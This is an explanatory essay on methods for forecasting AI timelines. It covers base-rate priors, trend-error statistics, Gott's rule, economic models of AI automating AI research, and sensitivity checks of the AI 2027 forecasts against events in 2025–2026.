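Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with other achievements. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years, and adjusted for the failures that a list of successes leaves out. Notable mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least relevant comparison, have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. He settled on N = 300, with a range from 100 to 1,000. This gives a 25% chance of success in the first century of research, and a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance from 2020 to 2036.

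Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in a research input instead of a calendar year. Using the total work done by AI researchers raised the estimate for 2036 to 8%, and using the compute of the largest training run raised it to 15%. These estimates are higher because both quantities have grown quickly, so each year contains many trials. After giving some weight to each version, and 10% to AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the chance at 10% by about 2044 and the median arrival date after 2100.

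In the compute version, the yearly chance of arrival also falls when growth in training compute slows. There are about 158 trials a year when the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.8-fold a year and 34 when it grows 1.4-fold, so a slowdown from the first rate to the second cuts the yearly chance almost fivefold. The method doesn't predict when growth will slow.

In Davidson's report, the trials are only a convenient way to construct a distribution over the total effort that AGI will take, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly. With N = 300, the distribution gives a 50% chance that AGI will take more than 299 years of research. A forecaster who finds that too slow or too fast can change N. Judging the distribution directly answers an objection from one reader of the forum edition of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, who called the method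 useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut first trial and that the first trial's chance of success could not determine the chances of all later ones.

The more serious objection, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method ignores progress. Between 2020 and 2026 the yearly chance in the calendar version fell from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Time horizons grew more than 200-fold in the second half of that period, but the formula doesn't use them. Epoch AI's compute-based essay, which does account for progress, gave transformative AI a 47% chance of arriving before 2043. Davidson meant his result as a starting point that people would update with other evidence. It is most useful as a check on forecasters who consider AGI within decades absurd. On his numbers, 64 years of failure are only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon, and anyone who gives it much less than a 5% chance by 2036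 must have expected from the outset that it would take many centuries.

### How far technology trends have strayed

A second approach is to accept the trend and measure how wrong similar extrapolations have been. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected historical costs for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts of these costs, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes.

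In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A technology that falls behind its trend therefore has no tendency to catch up. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from a limited record. The expected squared error is then roughly

**squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term is the effect of future shocks, and the second is the effect of having misjudged the trend. They are equal when τ = m, so a forecast that looks further ahead than its record goes back is mostly at the mercy of the estimated growth rate. (The full formula multiplies the whole expression by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it for a record of five yearly changes but matters little for a long one.) Real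 errors grew with distance as the full formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen about 10% a year over 33 years, with typical shocks of 15%. From these figures they calculated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

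For AI, the method applies most naturally to the price of computing, because falling prices would drive most of the growth in compute once spending levels off. Suppose that operations per dollar have improved 1.4-fold a year for 15 years. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, and the fitted line implies a K of about 0.12 orders of magnitude at this rate. The forecasts below use that K and double the squared error, as the tests require.

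| Years ahead | Median improvement | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5-fold | 1.5-fold to 20-fold |
| 10 | 29-fold | 4-fold to 220-fold |
| 20 | 840-fold | 28-fold to 25,000-fold |

A record of 60 years instead of 15 would narrow the last range to between 64-fold and 11,000-fold, which still spans more than two orders of magnitude. A forecast that uses one fixed rate for the slow phase is therefore much too precise, even if its date for the slowdown is right.

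The method treats the end of a trend as one more shock of ordinary size. Farmer and Lafond reply that some of their technologies did change course, and that these breaks were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. But they began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting in the middle of a trend does not know which group the technology will end up in. Progress also tended to be somewhat slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

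They also warn that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than cost does. AI spending and the number of chips resemble production more than cost, so the error formula is a poor guide to them. Predicting costs from cumulative production instead of time doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

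### Gott's rule

The third method uses only a trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critical paper by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts how the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott assumed that he was not visiting at any special moment in the Wall's existence, so there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of it. In that case, the Wall's remaining life would be between a third of its age and three times its age, or between 2 years 8 months and 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

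In general, if something has lasted A years,

**chance that it ends within the next F years = F / (A + F)**

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the trend is 16 years old. The rule gives the trend a 5/21, or 24%, chance of ending within five years and a 50% chance of ending within 16. The 95% interval for the time it has left runs from five months to 624 years.

These probabilities can replace the three slowdown points in the invented example. The median wait then falls to 6.9 years and the 90th percentile to 28 years, because the rule gives fast growth a 57% chance of lasting through all 12 orders of magnitude.

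Caves objects to Gott's rule because, once something's age is known, its chance of surviving longer depends on how long such things usually last. Half of all things now in progress are in the first half of their existence, but this applies to things of unknown age. In 1999 Caves compiled a list of 24 dogs and picked out the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each dog at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves later confirmed that he would have won all six bets.

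Caves concludes that Gott's rule is reasonable only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Under that rule, 64 years without AGI imply a 16/80, or 20%, chance of AGI within the next 16 years. Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer, so it has the same weakness. Davidson's N in effect supplies the missing time scale.

Money and electricity set identifiable scales for training compute. If it grew fourfold a year for another 16 years, the largest run would take about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That is more than 300 times what a year of the world's present electricity could power, even on chips 50 times as efficient as the H100. A rule that gives this growth an even chance leaves out what is known about money and electricity supply. Beyond the next few years, those limits should take precedence over the rule.

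Gott's rule suits algorithmic progress better, because nobody knows how long that progress should last. The usual measurements start in 2012, so the chance that it ends within five years is 5/19, or 26%. But the result depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. If progress since 2012 continued a trend that began with the field in 1956, the chance is 5/75, or 7%.

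## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Rules based on a trend's age assume that the trend's causes will keep working as before. That may not hold for algorithmic progress, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. Better AI can do more of that research, which leads to still better AI. Genewein and colleagues note that such a loop could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but that frictions usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows when those frictions will set in for AI research.

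### The feedback equation

Davidson and Houlden, whose estimate of the room left for better algorithms appears above, model the progress of software, by which they mean every source of AI progress except additional compute. Their equation adds researchers to the one used earlier for algorithms:

**S′ = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)**

S is the level of software and S′ is the speed at which it improves. L is research labour, C is compute for experiments, and a is a constant. As before, α is the weight of labour and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, while λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

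While people do the research, L is the number of staff. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(αλ−β), so it rises over time if αλ is greater than β and falls if αλ is smaller. Davidson and Houlden write this threshold as r > 1, where r = αλ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Each doubling time follows from the one before:

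**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(αλ × (1/r − 1))**

Full automation of research is not enough for runaway progress. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

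### Fading, accelerating and reaching a ceiling

Suppose αλ is 0.5 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, which is close to what Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply. To represent a ceiling, they lower r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. The table shows how many months it takes software to double a given number of times. Davidson and Houlden's range for the room left to improve runs from 20 doublings, which is a millionfold gain or 6 orders of magnitude, to 53 doublings, which is 16 orders of magnitude.

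| Doublings | r = 0.5, no ceiling | r = 2, no ceiling | r starts at 2, ceiling at 20 doublings | r starts at 2, ceiling at 53 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 75 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 435 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 2,470 | 6.1 | 329 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 2.5 million | 6.3 | Never | 9.0 |

If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so progress slows. If r is 2 and there is no ceiling, software would become infinite after 6.3 months, which shows only that the equation cannot hold for long without a ceiling.

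The last two columns hardly differ for the first ten doublings, but after a year software has gained 5 orders of magnitude under the low ceiling and 13 under the high one. A ceiling has even less effect on when the jump starts, because that depends on when AI becomes able to do the research. But it can affect which milestones the jump reaches. A milestone 5 orders of magnitude away arrives within a year under either ceiling. A milestone 8 orders away arrives in about seven months under the high ceiling. Under the low one, software can supply only six of the eight orders. If cheaper hardware has to supply the other two at 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, the milestone takes at least 11 years.

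Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, well before software reaches the ceiling. If r starts at 2, this happens halfway to the ceiling, measured in doublings. If r starts at 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, it happens a sixth of the way there, and doublings never become much faster than the first. Even so, with the low ceiling, software improves about 1,500-fold in the first year, mostly because research was already fast at the start.

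(In the last column, the fastest doublings take two days. Training a new model takes much longer than that at present, so developers would have to use part of each gain to shorten training runs.)

A loop can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses compute for two processes. If each uses half the compute and AI improves only one of them, even an infinite improvement only halves the total. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed can get at most twice as fast.

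### Four models of the loop

Several forecasters have built this feedback into a full model. They differ mainly in what they expect to slow it down.

| Model | Issued | What slows the loop | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's full takeoff model | 2023 | Tasks that AI cannot yet do | AGI in 2040 |
| GATE, from Epoch AI | 2025 | Tasks that AI cannot yet do | AGI in 2034 |
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | Harder ideas and a ceiling on software, with compute fixed | 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year |
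| AI Futures model, with Lifland's settings | December 2025 | Harder ideas and scarce compute for experiments | Automated coder in late 2030, with a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year after that |

Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, the two models that adopted Cotra's compute requirement, let AI take over software and hardware research task by task. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms have grown faster than Davidson expected, and his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data.

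Results of such models depend heavily on how well plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Davidson used 0.67 and GATE uses 0.61, with a range from 0.17 to 0.83. A formula from Tadepalli shows what these values imply. If h is the share of research tasks that only people can do, then even unlimited AI labour on the other tasks can speed up research by a factor of no more than

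**h^(−1/(1−σ))**

If people still do 10% of tasks, the limit is about 1,100-fold at Davidson's value of σ and 370-fold at GATE's. Across GATE's range for σ, the limit runs from 16-fold to 760,000-fold, so anyone who uses such a model should vary σ before trusting its dates.

Davidson and Houlden's model starts later, when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast. It cannot predict when that will happen. They assume that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6. Besides the result in the table, they find a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in under a year. They attribute only half of progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one takes six years' worth of software gains. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope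 calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

The AI Futures model divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, at a date that depends on the anchors described earlier. In the second, AI improves its *research taste*, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The third stage begins once AI no longer needs people for any of this. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecasts were 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the AI that matches the best researcher.

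Research taste is central because a company with a fixed stock of chips soon has more code than it can test, and can then progress faster only by learning more from each experiment. In the median simulation, improvements in taste alone do not make the loop self-sustaining, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Compute also grows in the model, so superintelligence can follow even without a self-sustaining loop. The model's probability of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder is 43%, which Lifland raises to 60%, partly because AI could also speed up chip design and production.

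The project's previous model, from April 2025, shows how much this feedback can distort a forecast. It assumed in effect that if AI doubled research speed, the growth rate of software would double permanently. But if ideas get harder to find, a one-off doubling of research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Correcting this, and assuming less help from AI before it can automate coding, moved the median forecast for full automation of coding about two years later. Allowing for experimental compute added another year.

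### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

In the basic equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year students could then outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His paper, dated 27 October 2026, therefore separates two ways AI progress feeds back into research. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

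Neither is enough without the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply while the work reserved for people holds up everything else. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers does not grow. Progress accelerates only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

**efficiency returns = g_E / g_R**

**capability returns = k × s × g_H / ((1 − σ) × g_R)**

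Here g_E, g_R and g_H are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, research staff and time horizons, expressed as natural logarithms, and s is the share of horizon growth that comes from software rather than compute. The constant k describes how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31 from METR's tasks. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the hours that still need people.

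In these units, the growth rates given earlier for efficiency and staff are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 1.07. The capability returns are 3.45. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only capability was sufficient in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose.

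Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw produces an explosion, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The central figure for that rate is a judgement. Tadepalli gave half the weight to falling prices for running open models and a sixth to each of three other estimates. Using the prices alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. One of the other estimates counts only gains that work equally well at any scale of training, and using it alone would give returns of about 0.1. That estimate is relevant because gains that require ever larger training runs cannot sustain a loop in which compute stays fixed. The capability figure is also less reliable than it looks, because only 15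 of the tasks used to estimate k take people more than four hours.

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments. Counting this compute as a research input raises the growth rate of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8.

### Whether scarce experiments stop the loop

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace research compute. They fitted two versions of the same kind of model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. When they counted compute in terms of experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10, which amounts to no substitution.

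The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute makes a large difference. Suppose that the two start with equal weight and that AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. Research output then rises 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, tenfold if it is 1 (as in Davidson and Houlden's model), twofold if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is 0.

Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If methods must be tested at the scale of the latest model, experiments need more compute as models grow, and additional AI researchers mostly wait for chips. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that compute-heavy experiments and months-long training runs could slow the feedback loop, but argue that developers may find ways around both. Lifland expects companies with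 vast amounts of AI labour to turn to research that needs less compute.

Even a perfect search for better algorithms might not help if the algorithms need more compute to pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

In this formula, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, in comparable units. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T, and after that capability doesn't improve until the developer has more chips. Past progress fits a milder version of the formula, since most measured efficiency gains have depended on scale. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

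The evidence does not justify treating experimental compute as either irrelevant or an absolute barrier. An elasticity near 1 is a reasonable central assumption, but a forecaster should also calculate the result with a value well below 1, because automating research changes the date least in that case.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Most of the direct evidence comes from the laboratories' own reports, which Cunningham and colleagues collected. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its models made them about four times as productive. The company also says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that runs coding systems for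 its own staff grew 100-fold in six months.

These figures show that researchers use AI much more than before, but not how much faster they improve AI. More code does not mean proportionally more progress. The fourfold estimate is also self-reported, as are the smaller productivity gains of 1.4-fold to twofold in METR's survey of technical workers.

Anthropic measures automation more systematically. It divides its model research into 378 kinds of task, weights them by the staff time they take, and rates how far AI has automated each. But as Tadepalli notes, it has published only aggregate shares, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings. A large automated share would also speed up research less than one might expect. If a quarter of all research tasks were fully automated, research would be at most 2.1 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula with GATE's elasticity.

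Cunningham and colleagues, in the version of their paper from September 2026, estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1:

**return to research × research gain per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency**

The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Capability is the score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. One unit of efficiency, a 2.7-fold gain, adds about 6.5 points. Each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

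Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. If AI gave researchers no net help then and now makes them four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. That is well below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. To reach 15% per point over the same period, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

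But the gap is too narrow to be reassuring. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, the return to research doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the same fourfold gain would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

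A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on. If a company doubles its other research inputs, efficiency eventually rises almost fivefold instead of twofold. If the productivity gain is twofold rather than fourfold, efficiency rises 2.6-fold. So METR's later finding that capability growth at Anthropic has roughly doubled does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because compute and staff were growing throughout and the threshold concerns what would happen if they stopped growing.

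### Adding the loop to a forecast

A forecaster can run an ordinary compute-based forecast up to the point where AI can do the research, then add a jump whose size depends on r and the ceiling. The result depends on whether AI reaches that point before growth in compute slows.

In the earlier example, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for three years and by 0.2 orders a year after that. Without feedback, a milestone 6 orders of magnitude away would arrive in 18 years. If AI can automate research after a gain of 3 orders, just as growth slows, and software then improves as it does in the case where r starts at 1.2, the milestone arrives in about four years. If automation takes a gain of 4 orders, automation comes five years later and the milestone arrives after about eight and a half years. If automation takes more than 6 orders, the feedback doesn't affect the date.

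The forecaster also has to decide how likely such a jump is. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. Those answers predate the evidence from 2026, so they are probably too low now.

The jump may also be narrower than a forecast of transformative AI requires. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in the near term on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A forecaster whose milestone is a sharp rise in world output should therefore apply the speed-up to research tasks and assume a smaller one for other tasks, unless faster research also produces systems that learn unfamiliar work from little data.

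## Testing how fragile the forecast is

A forecast that allows for AI doing AI research needs a dozen or more inputs, many of which are judgements, so its median date can look much more certain than it is. A forecaster can find the weak points by changing one input at a time, changing several together, trying a different curve, using another group's inputs, and comparing the results with events.

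The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project published it with the code for its forecasts. Critics found mistakes in the code, and the project has since moved its dates by years in both directions.

### One input at a time, then several together

Suppose again that effective compute starts at 10²⁷·⁴ FLOP and the milestone requires 10³². Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for three years and by 0.45 a year after that, so the milestone is 6.6 years away. Each row of the table changes only one input.

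| Input | Values tried | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (FLOP) | 10²⁹ to 10³⁵ | 1.6 to 13.2 |
| Growth after the slowdown (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.65 to 0.18 | 5.5 to 11.9 |
| Growth before the slowdown (orders of magnitude a year) | 1.3 to 0.75 | 4.6 to 8.2 |
| Years until the slowdown | 5 to 2 | 4.6 to 7.8 |

A published forecast of five to nine years would fail this test, because changing the requirement alone can move the date earlier than five years or later than nine. Very slow growth after the slowdown can also move it past nine years.

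Varying an assumption shows how fragile a forecast is only if the values tried include some that could change the result. One of the two models behind *AI 2027* began by forecasting when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The modellers fitted a curve to the scores, assuming they would level off at 2.0, then tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), points out that all these ceilings are above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach it. The simulation code also did not use the fitted curve, because each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand.

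Changing inputs one at a time can also hide how they interact. In the table, raising the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP adds 6.7 years, and lowering the later growth rate to 0.18 adds 5.3. Making both changes adds 22 years, rather than the 12 you would get by adding their separate effects, because the higher requirement means more growth has to happen at the slower rate.

Forecasters usually test combinations of inputs by drawing each one at random from its own distribution, thousands of times. The draws can also show which input matters most, as when Tadepalli traced 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion to the rate of efficiency progress. But they can't measure the effect of an input the forecaster has fixed. The *AI 2027* time-horizon model started every simulation at 15 minutes. Its steepening version also fixed each doubling at 10% shorter than the last, although this percentage was one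 of the inputs that most influenced the date.

### A different curve

That model forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then

**months for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α**

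The original values were 4.5 months for T and 10% for α. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about 1.5 months (roughly 250 working hours), and another thought it would need about 10 years (roughly 20,000 working hours). The table shows how long it takes to reach each horizon from a starting point of 15 minutes, not counting any help from AI in the research.

| Each doubling shorter by | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours |
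|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 8% | 32 | 42 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |

Disagreement about the required time horizon changes the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the steepest curve. The shape of the curve therefore affects both the date and how much the date depends on the required time horizon.

With α at 10%, the time horizon becomes infinite after T/α, or 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal considered this a serious flaw. Under this formula, a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds today would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then double infinitely many times in the 45th.

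The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that if the present time horizon were that short, the present doubling time should be longer, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it also means the forecast depends on T, which is hard to measure, and α, which nobody has measured.

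The project argues that the curve steepens because long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills gets better at all long tasks at once. titotal doubts this because an amateur with a tutorial can often do a week-long job but a year-long one takes experience, and because AI has fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. Lifland tried to check the curve's shape by estimating how hard each successive doubling would be, without first seeing what his estimates implied. His estimates suggested that the project's curve steepened too early. The project kept the curve because it found no better one that was as simple, but reduced the median for α to 8%.

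We can't tell from past data which shape of curve is right. titotal fitted two steepening curves to METR's 11 readings, and they matched the data about equally well, but one puts the time horizon at infinity by 2030 and the other puts it at a few months. The project agreed with this point.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo tried the swap on the project's newer model. Replacing the steepening curve with an exponential, and changing nothing else, delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. He doubted that he should have kept his other inputs fixed, because someone who believes in a different curve may also interpret a given time horizon differently. A forecaster who changes the curve therefore has to re-estimate the other inputs, or the test will overstate the effect.

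### Another group's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. Some questions closely matched inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when someone could afford the compute for transformative AI. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' answers into that model and leaves Cotra's estimates of how much compute is required unchanged.

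| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

The median moved back about 40 years, from 2050 to about 2090. It was about 2065 with the most aggressive of the superforecasters' inputs and after 2100 with the most conservative. The chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the change, followed by the slower fall in prices. A forecast fails this check if inputs from another competent group move its date outside the published range.

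That does not make the later date more accurate. Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 showed that computing was already cheaper than either side had predicted, with Cotra closer. The superforecasters' figure for the largest training run was also too low by then. If it doubled every 8.4 years, it would only reach about $300 million in 2050, the figure used earlier for the largest run of 2025. Cotra's $1 billion was about three times too high. Both predicted far too little growth in spending. Training costs have recently doubled about every nine months, though that pace cannot last until 2050. The superforecasters did better on algorithms, where measured halving times have been under a year.

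Some of the differences come from the tournament's questions. It asked about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The tournament's question about algorithms covered only image recognition. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three main questions.

### Comparison with events

A forecaster can run a model backwards from its starting date to see whether it reproduces the past. When titotal did this with *AI 2027*'s time-horizon model, AI multiplied the speed of research in 2022 by about 0.6, which means it would have been slowing research down by about 40%.

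The cause was a mistake in the code. The modellers had estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. They had meant to interpolate only the excess over 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier, so at the halfway point AI made research 3.06 times as fast instead of 1.87. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, correcting this delayed the median by about nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

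The project replaced the model in December 2025. With median inputs, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 on the steepening curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031, three to five years later. The corrections described earlier, to AI's help with research and the compute that experiments need, account for three of the five years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, slower projected growth in compute and staff added a fourth year, and other changes to the inputs added the fifth.

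New measurements of time horizons account for only about 0.6 years of the five. Most of the rest came from rethinking how research works, which the modellers could have done in April. The first model's uncertainty range did not cover that kind of error, because every simulation shared the same assumptions.

New data then moved the dates the other way.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
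|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

(The first row follows the April update, which gives slightly earlier starting points than the 2030 and mid-2032 published in December.)

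AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change mainly by faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, measured at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant pace, so up to a third of the change in his forecast came from a new judgement about the requirement.

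The November change followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that report to estimate that AI itself now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

Such a surprise should reduce confidence in the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that a model was sound, and that the event had a 4% chance if it was and a 30% chance if it was not. After the event, the forecaster should be only 55% sure. Lifland and colleagues are looking for the mistake but have reached no firm conclusion. They also kept only the simulations that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027 for a *superhuman AI researcher*. This is the point at which a company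 would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. That median comes from a small and unusual subset of simulations, produced by a model that may be wrong. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, although several of these rely on Anthropic's own figures.

The size of the surprise is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and guesses that about 80% of it is due to AI. At the low end, AI's contribution is only about 1.2-fold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year, so the low-end figure would match his forecast. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the matter, and one sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)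 complained that the report "is missing too much".

### The record so far

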